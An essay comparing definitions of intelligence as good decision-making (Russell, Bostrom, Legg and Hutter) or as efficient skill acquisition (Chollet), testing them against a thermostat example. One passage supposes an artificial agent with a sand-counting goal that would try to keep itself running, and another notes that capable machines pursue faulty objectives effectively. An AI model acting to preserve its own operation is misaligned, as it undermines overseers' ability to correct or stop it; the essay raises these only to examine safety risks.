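# Defining intelligence by good decisions or by how efficiently skills are acquired

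## What the two definitions say, and the terms needed to compare them

Psychologists and computer scientists have proposed dozens of definitions of intelligence without agreeing on one. Most draw on one or both of two ideas: that an intelligent system acts in ways that serve its goals, and that an intelligent system learns to do new things. In people the two abilities usually go together, so we rarely need to distinguish them in everyday speech, but a machine can have one without the other. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, without error, but it never learns anything, because its maker built in the one thing it can do. It therefore has at least a little intelligence if intelligence means choosing well, but none if it means acquiring skills.

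Three definitions matter for this disagreement. On the good-decision definition, a system is intelligent to the extent that its choices can be expected to achieve its goals. Because this definition uses expected rather than actual results, someone who bets the rent on roulette and wins has still decided badly. On the breadth definition, from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), a system is intelligent to the extent that it achieves goals across many environments. Their formula is a weighted sum of the system's performance over an infinite set of environments. On the efficiency definition, from Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), a system is intelligent to the extent that it acquires new skills from little built-in knowledge and little experience. Chollet's formula roughly divides the skill a system reaches by the sum of what it knew at the start and what it learned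 on the way.

The good-decision and efficiency definitions conflict most sharply. The breadth definition scores results, as the good-decision definition does, but it also resembles the efficiency definition, because a system can hardly get good results in many different environments unless it can adapt to them.

### Environment, skill, scope and experience

An environment is whatever a system acts on and receives observations and rewards from. In Legg and Hutter's model, the two take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number for how good the present situation is, and the system responds with an action. In one of their examples, which fits the thermostat, the observation "cold" comes with a reward of 0, "warm" with 1 and "hot" with 0.3. They use rewards because nobody can explain a goal in words to a dog or to most machines, but a trainer can convey one with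 treats.

A task is an environment with a way of scoring performance in it. Cooling a cellar to store wine and cooling it to sleep there are different tasks, even if the cellar and the cooling unit are the same. In Legg and Hutter's model, the rewards come from the environment, so a full description of the environment also specifies the task.

Skill is how well a system performs a given task at a given time. Two typists who both manage sixty words a minute have the same skill, even if one took a month to reach that speed and the other took three years. Chollet makes this definition precise by separating the system that learns from what he calls a skill program, a frozen copy of what the system can do at one task at one moment. Skill is then the frozen copy's average score over all the test runs it might face. On this account, when a training procedure produces a chess program, only the program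 has skill at chess.

Scope is the range of tasks on which someone judges a system, together with the value they place on each task. A restaurant hiring a cook cares about cooking. A family hiring household help also cares about driving and calming a tired child, so the two employers may rank the same applicants in opposite orders without either being wrong. Chollet accepts that these values are subjective. He writes that anyone who wants to measure human-like intelligence would place high value on tasks that matter to people and none on the rest.

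Experience is the relevant new information about a task that a system receives while learning it, so hours of practice are a poor measure of it. A card player who understood a rule at the first explanation gains no experience from hearing it nine more times, or from irrelevant chatter during the lesson. Chollet gives the example of a course with 100 steps. All 100 count as experience for a slow learner that needs them all, but only the first ten count for a fast learner that has everything it needs by then.

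Some tests only repeat what the learner met in training, so experience alone does not show how much the learner had to work out for itself. Chollet therefore adds generalization difficulty, which is how far the solution needed in new situations differs from the simplest one that worked in training. For a driver who has practised on dry roads, a test on dry roads has very low generalization difficulty. A test on ice has more, because the driver must change habits that worked in practice.

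### Algorithmic complexity

Both formulas measure information using algorithmic complexity, also called Kolmogorov complexity. The algorithmic complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can produce it by printing "0" a trillion times. The shortest program for a trillion digits from coin tosses will almost certainly be about as long as the string, because it has to contain the digits.

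There are far fewer short programs than long strings, and each program produces at most one string. Fewer than one string in a thousand therefore has a program more than ten binary digits (bits) shorter than itself.

Program length depends on the computer that runs the program, so a definition built on algorithmic complexity has to name a reference machine, the universal computer used to measure program lengths. Legg and Hutter explain that the choice of machine can change the complexity of any string only by a limited amount, because a program written for one machine will run on another if a translator is put in front of it, and the translator has the same length whatever the string. They expect the translator to be short for reasonable machines. Even a few bits can matter a great deal, though, once a formula turns bits into weights, as Legg and Hutter's does. They also acknowledge that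 no program can compute algorithmic complexity in general, so anyone applying the definition has to approximate it.

### Two senses of "prior"

The word "prior" turns up in both the breadth and the efficiency literature with different meanings, and much confusion comes from mixing them.

Chollet uses "priors" to mean built-in knowledge, the information about a task that a system holds before it starts to learn. According to the theory of development he relies on, a human infant already expects objects to persist when out of sight and has some grasp of small numbers. A chess program may start with a library of openings. Chollet measures built-in knowledge as the share of the shortest adequate solution that the starting system already supplies. Suppose the shortest program that plays a game well enough is 1,000 bits long, and that someone with full access to the starting system would need only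 200 more bits to write it. The built-in knowledge is then (1,000 − 200) / 1,000, or 0.8. Only relevant information counts, so a library of chess openings adds almost nothing to the figure for a robot learning to cook.

The other sense is the weighting prior, meaning the probabilities that a definition assigns to environments when it averages performance over them. Legg and Hutter need one because there are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have an equal share of the total weight. They give simpler environments more weight. Each additional bit in the shortest description of an environment halves its weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts for 1/1,024 as much. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) says this weighting encourages agents to apply Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.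 Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in those at or below 100 bits.

In a school exam, the weighting prior is the number of marks the examiner assigns to each question, and built-in knowledge is what a candidate already knew before the course began. Either can change without affecting the other.

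The two senses of "prior" are easy to confuse, partly because they coincide in the famous case of AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed. AIXI gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, but it cannot run on any real computer. Its starting beliefs about which environment it is in are exactly the probabilities that the measure uses as weights. Any other agent's starting beliefs can differ from those weights. The claim that intelligence is "relative to priors" therefore combines two independent claims, that a verdict depends on how the person measuring weights the environments and that it depends on how much the system knew at the outset.

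### Where the two ideas come from

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered 70-odd definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Some are close to the good-decision definition. James Albus defined intelligence as the ability to act appropriately in an uncertain environment, where appropriate action is whatever raises the probability of success. Others focus on learning. The psychologist Herbert Woodrow called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity", and the AI researcher Roger Schank said that it "means getting better over time". Legg and Hutter identified three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an agent interacting with an environment, it relates to success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these into the breadth definition and regarded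 learning as implicit in it, since an agent that could not learn would not succeed very widely.

Chollet instead reads the same sentence as naming two separate things, skill at particular tasks ("achieving goals") and the ability to take on new ones ("a wide range of environments"). He thinks researchers who fail to separate them end up measuring skill at particular tasks.

Psychologists drew a similar distinction well before this. Raymond Cattell divided intelligence into fluid intelligence, a general and flexible ability to deal with new problems, and crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and abilities a person builds up over time. An adolescent may match an adult in fluid intelligence but have less crystallized intelligence because they have had fewer years to build it up. Chollet compares skill to crystallized intelligence and the ability to acquire skills to fluid intelligence. The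 good-decision definition fits crystallized intelligence less closely than this comparison suggests, because a person can reach a good decision by fresh reasoning just as well as from stored knowledge.

Chollet traces the split within AI research to two of the field's pioneers, Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy. Minsky described AI in 1968 as the science of making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. Chollet associates McCarthy with machines that do tasks they have never seen and that nobody has prepared them for, but this is a later paraphrase of McCarthy by José Hernández-Orallo, who studies the evaluation of AI. In McCarthy's own words, as Legg and Hutter record them, intelligence is "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", which is compatible with the good-decision definition. Chollet also notes that McCarthy expected generality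 to come from better stores of knowledge. The contrast is useful, but McCarthy is a doubtful forerunner of the efficiency definition.

### How to judge a definition

To compare definitions of a word that people use in several ways, *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) uses a method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who faced the same problem with the word "probability". Carnap thought that a precise replacement for a loose everyday concept can't be right or wrong, only more or less satisfactory, and he proposed four criteria for judging it. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one that people can use it in most of the cases where they used the old one. It should be exact. It should be fruitful, which for Carnap meant that it helps in stating general laws. It should also be as simple as the other three criteria allow. Defining intelligence as the time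 a person takes to run 100 metres would be exact and simple, but it would fail the similarity criterion.

The similarity requirement is loose, however. Carnap's example was "fish", which once covered whales and seals. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes them, and the gain in fruitfulness justified the break with ordinary usage. A clash between a definition and everyday speech, as in the thermostat case, is therefore evidence against the definition but does not refute it.

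Carnap also found that in some disputes about probability, people were talking about different things. Some meant the degree to which evidence supports a claim, others meant how often something happens in the long run, and he thought no broader concept covered both. The word "intelligence" may also refer to two separate concepts. Legg and Hutter come close to saying this when they remark that Cattell's distinction captures two notions of what the word means.

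Chen applies the four criteria to six definitions of intelligence: IQ scores, complex problem solving, maximizing reward, adapting to environments (where he places Legg and Hutter's definition), learning efficiency (where he places Chollet's) and the ability to predict. He finds that the ability to predict meets the criteria best but is incomplete, because it does not explain how a prediction leads to useful action. He therefore extends the definition to the ability to predict accurately and to benefit from the prediction.

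The ranking rests on Chen's own judgement under each heading, and his treatment of learning efficiency is partly unfair. He takes that definition to assume unlimited data and computing power, but Chollet does not assume this. Experience is in the denominator of Chollet's formula, so a system that needs more of it to reach the same skill gets a lower score. Chen's main complaint is that the definition does not fit ordinary use of the word "intelligence", and this complaint does not depend on the assumption. Studies find that children learn more efficiently than adults, so if intelligence is learning efficiency, people would seem to become less intelligent as they grow up, and few would describe growing up that way.

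## The case for defining intelligence as making good decisions

The best-known modern version of the good-decision definition comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who in *If We Succeed* (2022) equates a machine's intelligence with the degree to which its actions "can be expected to achieve its objectives". He traces the idea to Aristotle, who held that we deliberate about means and take the end as given. In the seventeenth century, Antoine Arnauld proposed that people should maximize expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Daniel Bernoulli later replaced money with utility, which is how much an outcome matters to the person choosing. In the twentieth century, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximizing expected utility. One condition is that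 a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

Suppose a driver can choose between a motorway, which takes 30 minutes on nine days out of ten and two hours on the tenth, and a back road that always takes 45 minutes. The motorway averages 39 minutes, so it is the better choice if she wants to spend as little time driving as possible. If she has to be at the airport within the hour, the back road is better, because the motorway would make her late one day in ten. The right decision therefore depends on her goal as well as on the roads.

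McCarthy (2007), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, limits intelligence to "the computational part" of the ability to achieve goals. The restriction matters because that ability also depends on strength, money and position. *Playing Taboo with Intelligence* gives the example of someone who receives ten billion dollars from Bill Gates and can then achieve far more, though hardly anyone would call them more intelligent for it. Russell's wording also works here if we judge a choice against the other choices open to the same person. The new billionaire has better options but may not choose among them any better than before.

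The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly takes intelligence to be roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general" in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He distinguishes it from rationality in the fuller sense that some philosophers use, and illustrates the difference with a character invented by Derek Parfit. This man cares about his future pain normally, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be excellent at planning how to get what he wants, and so be highly intelligent.

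Russell's definition concerns only what a system does, whereas McCarthy's and Bostrom's also refer to something inside it. If a player wins or draws every game of noughts and crosses by looking up each move in a printed table, she plays that game with perfect intelligence by Russell's definition but shows very little by Bostrom's, because she doesn't predict or plan anything. Russell's definition is easier to apply because it doesn't depend on knowing which computational procedures should be called intelligent, which McCarthy admitted nobody could yet say in general.

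### Why the expected result counts

Legg and Hutter use a game to show why actual success is the wrong test of intelligence. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks, "Yes or No?" If the player says yes, he gives her the note, and if she says no, he keeps it. An intelligent player might try both answers a few times, but by the 13th round she will have settled on yes. She does not know that the questioner will shoot her if she says yes in that round. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter attribute that player's survival to "dumb luck" and still regard yes as the most intelligent answer, given what the first player knows.

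The example also shows that a decision should be judged by the expectations of the person making it. The questioner knows about the gun, so he expects a yes to end in disaster. Yes is the intelligent answer only given the evidence the player has. This standard doesn't excuse people who avoid evidence. A driver who pulls out without looking has no reason to expect a collision, but looking is also an action, and she decided badly by not looking because it takes little effort and prevents many crashes.

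The player's evidence does not settle the matter alone, because after twelve rounds it is still logically possible for anything to happen in the 13th. She also has to assume that simple patterns tend to continue, and Legg and Hutter count such assumptions as part of intelligent choice. *A General Theory of Intelligence* gives a similar test for adaptive systems. A system counts as adaptive if it would achieve its goal in a future consistent with its past experience.

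Actual results still matter as evidence. A bad poker player can easily win one hand, but over thousands of hands the luck mostly evens out and the better player comes out ahead. Anyone applying the definition therefore needs either many results or another way to work out what the system's choices would usually lead to.

No real system can always find the choice with the best expected result. Every chess position has at least one best move, but no computer could find it by checking every possible continuation. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell therefore looks for the best possible program for a given machine in a given environment, taking into account the limited computation the machine can do before the world changes. By this standard, a chess program on a slow chip is optimal if no other program would do better on that chip, even if it loses to a program on a faster one.

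### How a system comes to have a goal

The definition applies only to systems that have goals. Legg and Hutter allow that something without a goal might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but nobody could observe its intelligence and it would have no practical consequences. In their model, the environment supplies the goal in the form of rewards. That suits a designed test, but outside a test we need another way to tell what a frog or a chess program is trying to do, if anything.

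Sutton (2016), in *The Definition of Intelligence*, argues that whether a system has a goal depends on the observer and is not really a property of the system itself. Sutton, a computer scientist who works on learning from rewards, borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that an observer takes a "stance" towards a system. The system has a goal when the observer can predict or control it better by thinking about outcomes than by thinking about mechanisms. A thermostat, for example, has a goal for the householder but not for the repairer. A weak player facing a chess computer does best to assume that it wants to checkmate her. The programmer may do better by working through the code, at least if the program does not look many moves ahead, and in that case it has no goal for the programmer.

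If goals depend on the observer, intelligence seems to depend on the observer too. A chess program would then stop being intelligent to its programmer once the programmer understood it well enough, even though it kept playing the same moves. This fits poorly with McCarthy's view that programs built entirely from well-understood mechanisms are still "somewhat intelligent". But the problem is smaller than it looks, because observers can't choose which description will serve them better. When a program searches deeply enough, even its author can't follow the calculation and has to predict its play as everyone else does, by asking which move is strongest.

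In a 2001 note, also about purpose, Sutton recalls a contrast drawn by the psychologist William James. An air bubble rising through water stops when it meets an upturned jar. A frog may get stuck there for a while, but it keeps trying different movements until it finds a way around. We can predict where the frog will end up without knowing which movements will get it there, so it is useful to describe it as having a goal. We could also describe a rock as perfectly achieving a goal of sitting still, but that would not help us predict anything we did not already know.

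The same behaviour can still fit more than one goal. A chess program that loses every game might be trying to win and failing, or trying to lose and succeeding, and its intelligence depends on which goal it has. We could find out by giving it a very weak opponent. If it were trying to win, it would sometimes succeed, but if it were good at trying to lose, it would still lose every game.

### Measuring success in bits

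Once we know the goal, we can try to measure how well a system achieves it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a measure he calls optimization power. It is based on how small a target the system has hit. We list the possible outcomes, rank them by the system's preferences and find the share that are at least as good as the one it achieved:

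optimization power = −log₂ (share of possible outcomes at least as good as the actual one)

If there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and the system gets the best, the share is 1/1,024 and the score is 10 bits. If it gets the fourth best, the share is 4/1,024, or 1/256, and the score is 8 bits. The worst outcome scores 0, since every outcome is at least as good. Each additional bit means the share is half as large.

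This score measures an outcome, so a lucky guess can get all 10 bits. To measure the quality of decisions, we have to average the score over many attempts and compare it with chance. Someone who picks at random among the 1,024 outcomes will average about 1.4 bits, so only an average well above that is evidence of good choices.

The score also depends on how we count the outcomes. Take a lock with a three-digit combination. If each of the 1,000 settings is a separate outcome, opening the lock scores almost 10 bits. If the only outcomes are "open" and "shut" and we give them equal weight, it scores 1 bit. We can remove this discrepancy by weighting each of the two outcomes by its probability under a random setting, which is 1 in 1,000 for "open".

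But we then have to decide what "by chance" means. Suppose a gardener wants her tomatoes to survive the summer, and they would do so nine years in ten if she left them alone. If "by chance" means doing nothing, she scores only 0.15 bits for keeping them alive, but she scores far more if it means watering, pruning and digging at random, which usually kills the plants. Both comparisons are reasonable, and the measure gives no reason to prefer either.

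Optimization power can also rank choices differently from expected utility, because it uses only the order of the outcomes, not how much better one is than another. Suppose the best of the 1,024 outcomes is worth 100 to someone, the second best 1 and the worst 0. She can have the second best for certain, which scores 9 bits, or take a gamble with equal chances of the best and the worst, which scores 5 bits on average. The gamble has an expected utility of 50 and the safe option only 1, so on the good-decision definition she should gamble, even though this lowers her expected score in bits. Optimization power is therefore only a rough measure of intelligence under that definition.

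MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* uses the term "optimization power" more loosely, for an agent's ability to shape the world according to its preferences. If two agents achieve the same amount but one uses far fewer resources, that one seems to be acting more intelligently, so MIRI suggests dividing optimization power by the resources used. This measures how efficiently an agent acts, whereas Chollet's definition is about how efficiently it learns.

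The division requires someone to decide how to weigh time, money and energy against each other, since they have no common unit. It can also produce strange rankings. A mediocre chess program on a phone would rank above a world-class one that used a thousand times as much computing power, unless the stronger program also scored at least a thousand times as many bits. McCarthy's restriction to "the computational part" deals with the ten billion dollars without producing such rankings, but it doesn't provide a numerical score.

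### What the definition offers

To apply Russell's definition, we need to know only a system's goal and behavior. MIRI counts this as an advantage because people can measure performance from outside without first settling whether a machine is conscious or merely calculates by brute force. Legg and Hutter similarly describe intelligence as the effect of capacities such as planning and abstract thought, and other capacities, including some that humans lack, might have the same effect. We can therefore compare very different systems if they share a goal. For example, if a person, a company and a computer program all try to make money on the stock market, we can ask whose decisions are better without asking whether they think alike.

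Under the good-decision definition, how a system came to make good decisions doesn't affect how intelligent it is. Suppose two doctors would prescribe the same treatment for every patient, one drawing on twenty years of practice and the other following an excellent manual. The definition counts them as equally intelligent at prescribing. Their patients have the same prospects, so a patient choosing between the doctors has no reason to rate one above the other.

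Bostrom uses the concept mainly because it helps us predict what a system will do. He imagines an artificial agent whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. If the agent is good at working out means to its ends, we can expect it to try to stay in operation so that it can do more counting. The same reasoning applies to many other goals. This is a good example of what Carnap meant by fruitfulness, because the concept helps us generalize about very different agents. Knowing how quickly the agent had acquired its skills would not by itself support the prediction.

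The definition covers only how a system pursues its goal, so a highly intelligent system can have a terrible goal. Russell considers this a serious danger because people are bad at stating their objectives completely, and a more capable machine will pursue a faulty objective more effectively. His remedy is to design machines that are uncertain about what people want and defer to them, rather than to count good goals as part of intelligence.

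Under this definition, learning matters only because it helps an agent make better decisions. For Russell, reasoning, planning and learning are all "in the service of acting". A delivery driver who never learns the streets will keep choosing bad routes, which lowers her score. But if she already knows every street and nothing changes, being able to learn faster would not raise her score.

Russell's definition also leaves open how to combine a system's results on different tasks. He rejects a single scale of machine intelligence, noting that a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, while a chess program plans very well but cannot remember. We can judge each by its own objective, but the definition gives no way to determine which is more intelligent overall, or how either compares with a thermostat that does its one job perfectly.

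## The thermostat objection and the answers to it

The thermostat is a problem for the good-decision definition. The objection runs as follows:

1. A system is intelligent to the extent that it makes good decisions.
2. A thermostat makes the best decision available at every step.
3. So a thermostat is highly intelligent.
4. But a thermostat is not highly intelligent.

These statements can't all be true. Anyone who wants to keep the definition has to argue either that thermostats are intelligent or that they do not make decisions. Otherwise the definition has to change, for example by counting only hard decisions, requiring good results in many environments, or requiring learning.

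### A thermostat and a person in the same cold room

To illustrate the objection with numbers, suppose a room starts cold and we watch it for ten steps. Each step scores 1 if the room is warm and 0 if it is cold. The wall has two unlabelled buttons, one for a heater and one for a cooling fan, and each machine runs only while something holds its button down. Running the heater for one whole step warms the room, which then stays warm until the end.

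The thermostat holds down the left button, which works the heater, whenever the room is cold. The room is cold in the first step and warm in the other nine, so the thermostat scores 9. Nothing could score higher, because the room starts cold.

Next, a person tries the same room without knowing which button is which. She briefly presses the left button in the first step and the right button in the second to see which machine starts. These presses are too short to change the temperature. In the third step she holds down the heater's button, so the room is warm from the fourth step on and she scores 7. She was more careful than she needed to be, but she could not have been sure of scoring 9 without knowing the wiring.

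Suppose an electrician reverses the wiring. The thermostat still holds down the left button whenever the room is cold, but that button now runs the fan. The room never warms up, and the thermostat scores 0. The person's test takes two steps whichever button runs the heater, so she scores 7 again.

If we apply the good-decision definition only to the original wiring, the thermostat gets the highest score. That score does not reflect that the thermostat could not adapt if someone swapped two wires.

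### An older objection about clocks

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle observed in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that a well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly, but we don't call either intelligent. We keep that word for the people responsible for the performance. To be intelligent, he wrote, is "not merely to satisfy criteria, but to apply them". Someone who applies criteria is ready to notice and correct mistakes, build on successes and learn from other people's examples.

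Ryle contrasts habit, in which each performance is a replica of the ones before it, with intelligent practice, in which "one performance is modified by its predecessors". Most adults walk along a pavement by habit. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark and in a high wind tests his footing, tends not to repeat a mistake and keeps using any trick that works, so he is learning to walk in those conditions as he goes. The thermostat's behaviour is closer to habit. With the wiring reversed, it fails nine times and still holds down the left button in the tenth step, as it did in the first.

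We can't tell from a single success which of the two we are looking at. In Ryle's example, a soldier hits the bull's eye, and we want to know whether it was luck or skill. If it was skill, he can hit the centre or come close again when the wind strengthens or the target moves, and if his second shot misses, the next few will probably get closer. Reversing the wiring is the same kind of test. Until the wiring is reversed, we can't tell from the scores that the person can do anything the thermostat can't.

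Ryle also distinguishes stupidity from ignorance, which helps the good-decision definition a little. The person lost two points because she did not know the wiring, whereas the thermostat's maker had built that knowledge in. Judged by what she knew, she may have chosen nearly as well as the thermostat. But she still gets no extra credit under the definition for being able to cope with either wiring.

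A person can even get better results by using less intelligence. Teaching notes from the University of the West Indies (UWI) point out that we may do better to replace an intelligent but unreflective way of doing something with a mechanical routine, and that much school mathematics consists of such routines. A pupil who has learned long division gets the right answer more reliably, and with less intelligence, than one who works out each problem from scratch.

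Ryle, however, judges intelligence by how someone performs now and would perform if things changed, not by how much practice or built-in knowledge they needed, so he was not proposing the efficiency definition. He doesn't call the seal intelligent, even though it learned its tricks and may have learned them quickly. His clock example is evidence only of how people use the word "intelligent", and by Carnap's standard a definition may depart from ordinary usage if it gains enough by doing so.

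### Accepting that thermostats have a trace of intelligence

One reply is that thermostats are intelligent, though only slightly. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, defends a similar claim about beliefs. He describes the paper as partly an attempt to define mental qualities in terms of the states of a machine, which Ryle had said nobody could or should do. He ascribes three beliefs to a simple thermostat (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. The beliefs meet several of his criteria for a good ascription because they are consistent, come from observation and lead to actions that serve the goal. He ascribes no other beliefs to the thermostat, not even about whether the heat is on.

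The philosopher John Searle thought this ridiculous. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints a passage in which he calls it his favourite among the exaggerated claims people have made for computers. McCarthy admits that he chose the example partly as a provocation, and that talk of beliefs is "of modest intellectual benefit" here because anyone can understand a thermostat without it. He still sees one gain, because a description in terms of beliefs fits all thermostats, while a description of the mechanism fits only those that measure temperature in the same way. He does not think complexity is the main issue, since a car is more complex than a thermostat but it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to it.

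In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) holds that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. A thermostat barely qualifies. Dennett notes that it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. He also notes that someone could connect the same device to a different sensor and use it to control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing inside it is specifically about rooms.

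At most, the two philosophers' arguments make it less strange to describe a thermostat as having a goal and acting on it. Neither argument is about intelligence, and a system can have beliefs and still be stupid.

A more serious difficulty is that the good-decision definition gives the thermostat full marks for intelligence rather than a trace, because the thermostat scored 9 out of a possible 9. To conclude that it has only a trace, we need to measure something else, such as how many beliefs a system has or how many tasks it can do. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett's essay written with AI safety in mind, recommends asking how much sense it makes to treat a system as an agent, rather than whether it is one. A thermostat would come near the bottom of that scale, but the scale measures how useful a description is to us, and a system could rank that low while making excellent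 decisions.

If we apply the definition consistently, we have to accept that a thermostat is perfectly intelligent at one very small task. This sounds less absurd if we always name the task, as Russell does with search engines and chess programs. But it is still a large departure from ordinary usage, so it needs some benefit to justify it. McCarthy concedes that the benefit is small for thermostats alone, so it would have to come from a theory that explains thermostats, chess programs and people in the same terms.

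### Denying that a thermostat decides anything

The UWI notes follow the philosopher John Kleinig in distinguishing the unintelligent from the non-intelligent. A daffodil is not red but could have been, whereas a sound wave is not the kind of thing that has a colour. Someone who makes a foolish choice is like the daffodil, because she could have chosen intelligently. If a thermostat is like the sound wave, it makes no decisions, good or bad, and the objection fails.

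This reply needs a test for what counts as deciding. A test that requires considering options before acting would exclude thermostats, but it would also exclude much intelligent human behaviour. Ryle points out that a witty person can make good jokes without being able to say what rules she follows. He also argues that the requirement leads to an infinite regress. Suppose an action is intelligent only if intelligent deliberation comes before it. People can deliberate well or badly, so that deliberation would also need intelligent deliberation before it, and so on. Nobody could ever begin, so some intelligent actions must happen without prior deliberation.

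Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, offers a better test, the unity condition. We may explain behaviour by wants and thoughts only if doing so unites episodes that would otherwise have little in common. He imagines an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One rule linking a stimulus to a movement covers everything it does, so we learn nothing more by adding that it wants food. Another animal gets food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells. These episodes share one feature, that the animal does something likely to get it food, so we have good reason to say that it wants food.

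A thermostat is like the animal with the tentacles, since one rule covers everything it does. Bennett accepts that his condition can be met to different degrees, but thinks some things do not meet it at all. He is writing about wants and thoughts, but the point also applies to decisions, because a system with neither wants nor thoughts would have nothing to base a decision on. McCarthy shows that one description fits many kinds of thermostat, but this does not answer Bennett, who requires the description to unite the varied behaviour of a single device.

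Even someone who accepts that thermostats have beliefs can doubt that they decide. McCarthy wants to call a machine's output a deliberate action if different intentions would have changed it. A thermostat passes this test if its setting counts as its intention, because turning down the dial changes what it does. But he also suggests that a machine intends an action if it believes it will perform the action and could do otherwise. A thermostat doesn't meet this condition, because it has no beliefs about its own actions.

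The unity condition restricts which systems the good-decision definition scores, without changing how it scores them. One awkward consequence is that we have to know how a system behaves outside a task before we can score its decisions at that task. Suppose a hotel pays a porter to sit in the cold room and hold down the left button whenever the room is cold. For ten steps he does exactly what the thermostat does, and he also scores 9. We say that he decides and the thermostat does not because of what else he does or would do, such as fetching the manager if the room stayed cold. Scores would also jump suddenly, since a thermostat given just enough variety of behaviour to meet the condition would go from no score to full marks.

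### Counting only hard decisions

Another possibility is that the thermostat's decisions are good but too easy to earn much credit. At each step it either holds down its button or does not, and a choice between two options is worth at most log₂ 2, or 1 bit. A chess player choosing among 32 legal moves faces a choice worth up to log₂ 32, or 5 bits. If we give credit in proportion to the bits, the thermostat gets only a little for each perfect choice. This explains, without counting the thermostat's beliefs, why people might say it has a trace of intelligence.

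We would have to use bits per decision rather than total bits. A thermostat that acts once a minute makes 10,080 choices in a week and could score up to 10,080 bits, while a chess player who makes 40 moves at 5 bits each can score no more than 200. Yudkowsky's optimization power would have the same problem if we applied it to a whole week of room temperatures.

Even for a single decision, the number of options is a poor guide to difficulty. A judge who must find a defendant guilty or not guilty after a month of conflicting evidence has two options, just as the thermostat does. Someone picking the largest number from a sorted list of 1,000 has 1,000 options but hardly needs to think. The judge's decision is hard because getting from the evidence to the right answer takes so much work. We could try to measure that work, but it depends on what the decision-maker already knows. Finding the way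 across a city, for example, is harder for a visitor than for a resident.

In the cold room with the original wiring, for example, the thermostat and the person face the same task. If we weight the task by its difficulty, we multiply both scores by the same number, so the thermostat still scores higher. The person gets more credit only if we count the task as harder for her because she did not know the wiring. But then we are rewarding her for what she worked out for herself, which brings us closer to the efficiency definition.

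### Requiring good results in many environments

The thermostat scores 9 under one wiring and 0 under the other, which suggests judging a system in more than one environment. If both wirings count equally, the person scores higher overall. Dennett imagines gradually adding to a thermostat's abilities. He gives it an eye that can recognize shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It could also choose its own fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. As it gains abilities, the device becomes harder to move to a water tank or a train without reorganizing it. If its surroundings change, it can detect the change and adjust.

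Dennett uses this example to explain when a machine's beliefs are really about heat, but it also helps show what breadth should mean. The simple thermostat can control a room, a tank or a train, but an engineer has to connect it to new equipment each time, so the engineer is the one who adapts. The definition should therefore count only the environments that a system can handle without someone refitting it.

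This requirement is still fairly easy to meet by brute force. A manufacturer could put a hundred simple controllers in a box with a switch that selects the right one for each job. The box would do well in a hundred environments, though every part would be as simple as a thermostat. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a more extreme device, which holds a conversation by looking up replies in an enormous table.

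Ryle would object to adding up the results at all. In a passage that the UWI notes reproduce, he asks how much efficiency there is in British Railways. We can compare this year's punctuality, accident rates and timetables with last year's, but he denies that these figures combine into a single stock of efficiency that we could measure. He thinks the same is true of intelligence.

The UWI notes prefer Schwartz's account, which defines intelligent activity as the effective, efficient and flexible use of one's skills. A generally intelligent person tends to do many different things intelligently, just as a prudent person tends to act prudently. If this is right, breadth helps us decide which people to call intelligent, but it can't be what makes an individual action intelligent. Someone who does a hundred things mechanically does not become intelligent by doing a hundred more in the same way.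 We would still need to explain why the thermostat doesn't perform its one task intelligently, and Schwartz's answer would be that it lacks flexibility.

### Requiring learning

The person did equally well under both wirings because she found out what the buttons did. McCarthy describes a real heating system that lacked this ability. It was too hot upstairs in his house because a stuck valve kept a controller from shutting off the hot water. He had wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly "believed" that it was cold there or the furnace thermostat wrongly "believed" that the water was cold, but neither was mistaken. The household worked around the problem by turning everything off until the whole house cooled, then letting both floors warm up together. The system was physically capable of doing the same, but it had no information that its action had failed.

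McCarthy concludes that a more advanced system would know whether its actions had succeeded, report any failures and adapt to them. This is close to Ryle's idea of practice that changes in response to earlier attempts. But McCarthy treats this ability as an improvement to a machine that already has beliefs, while Ryle thinks it is essential to intelligent practice.

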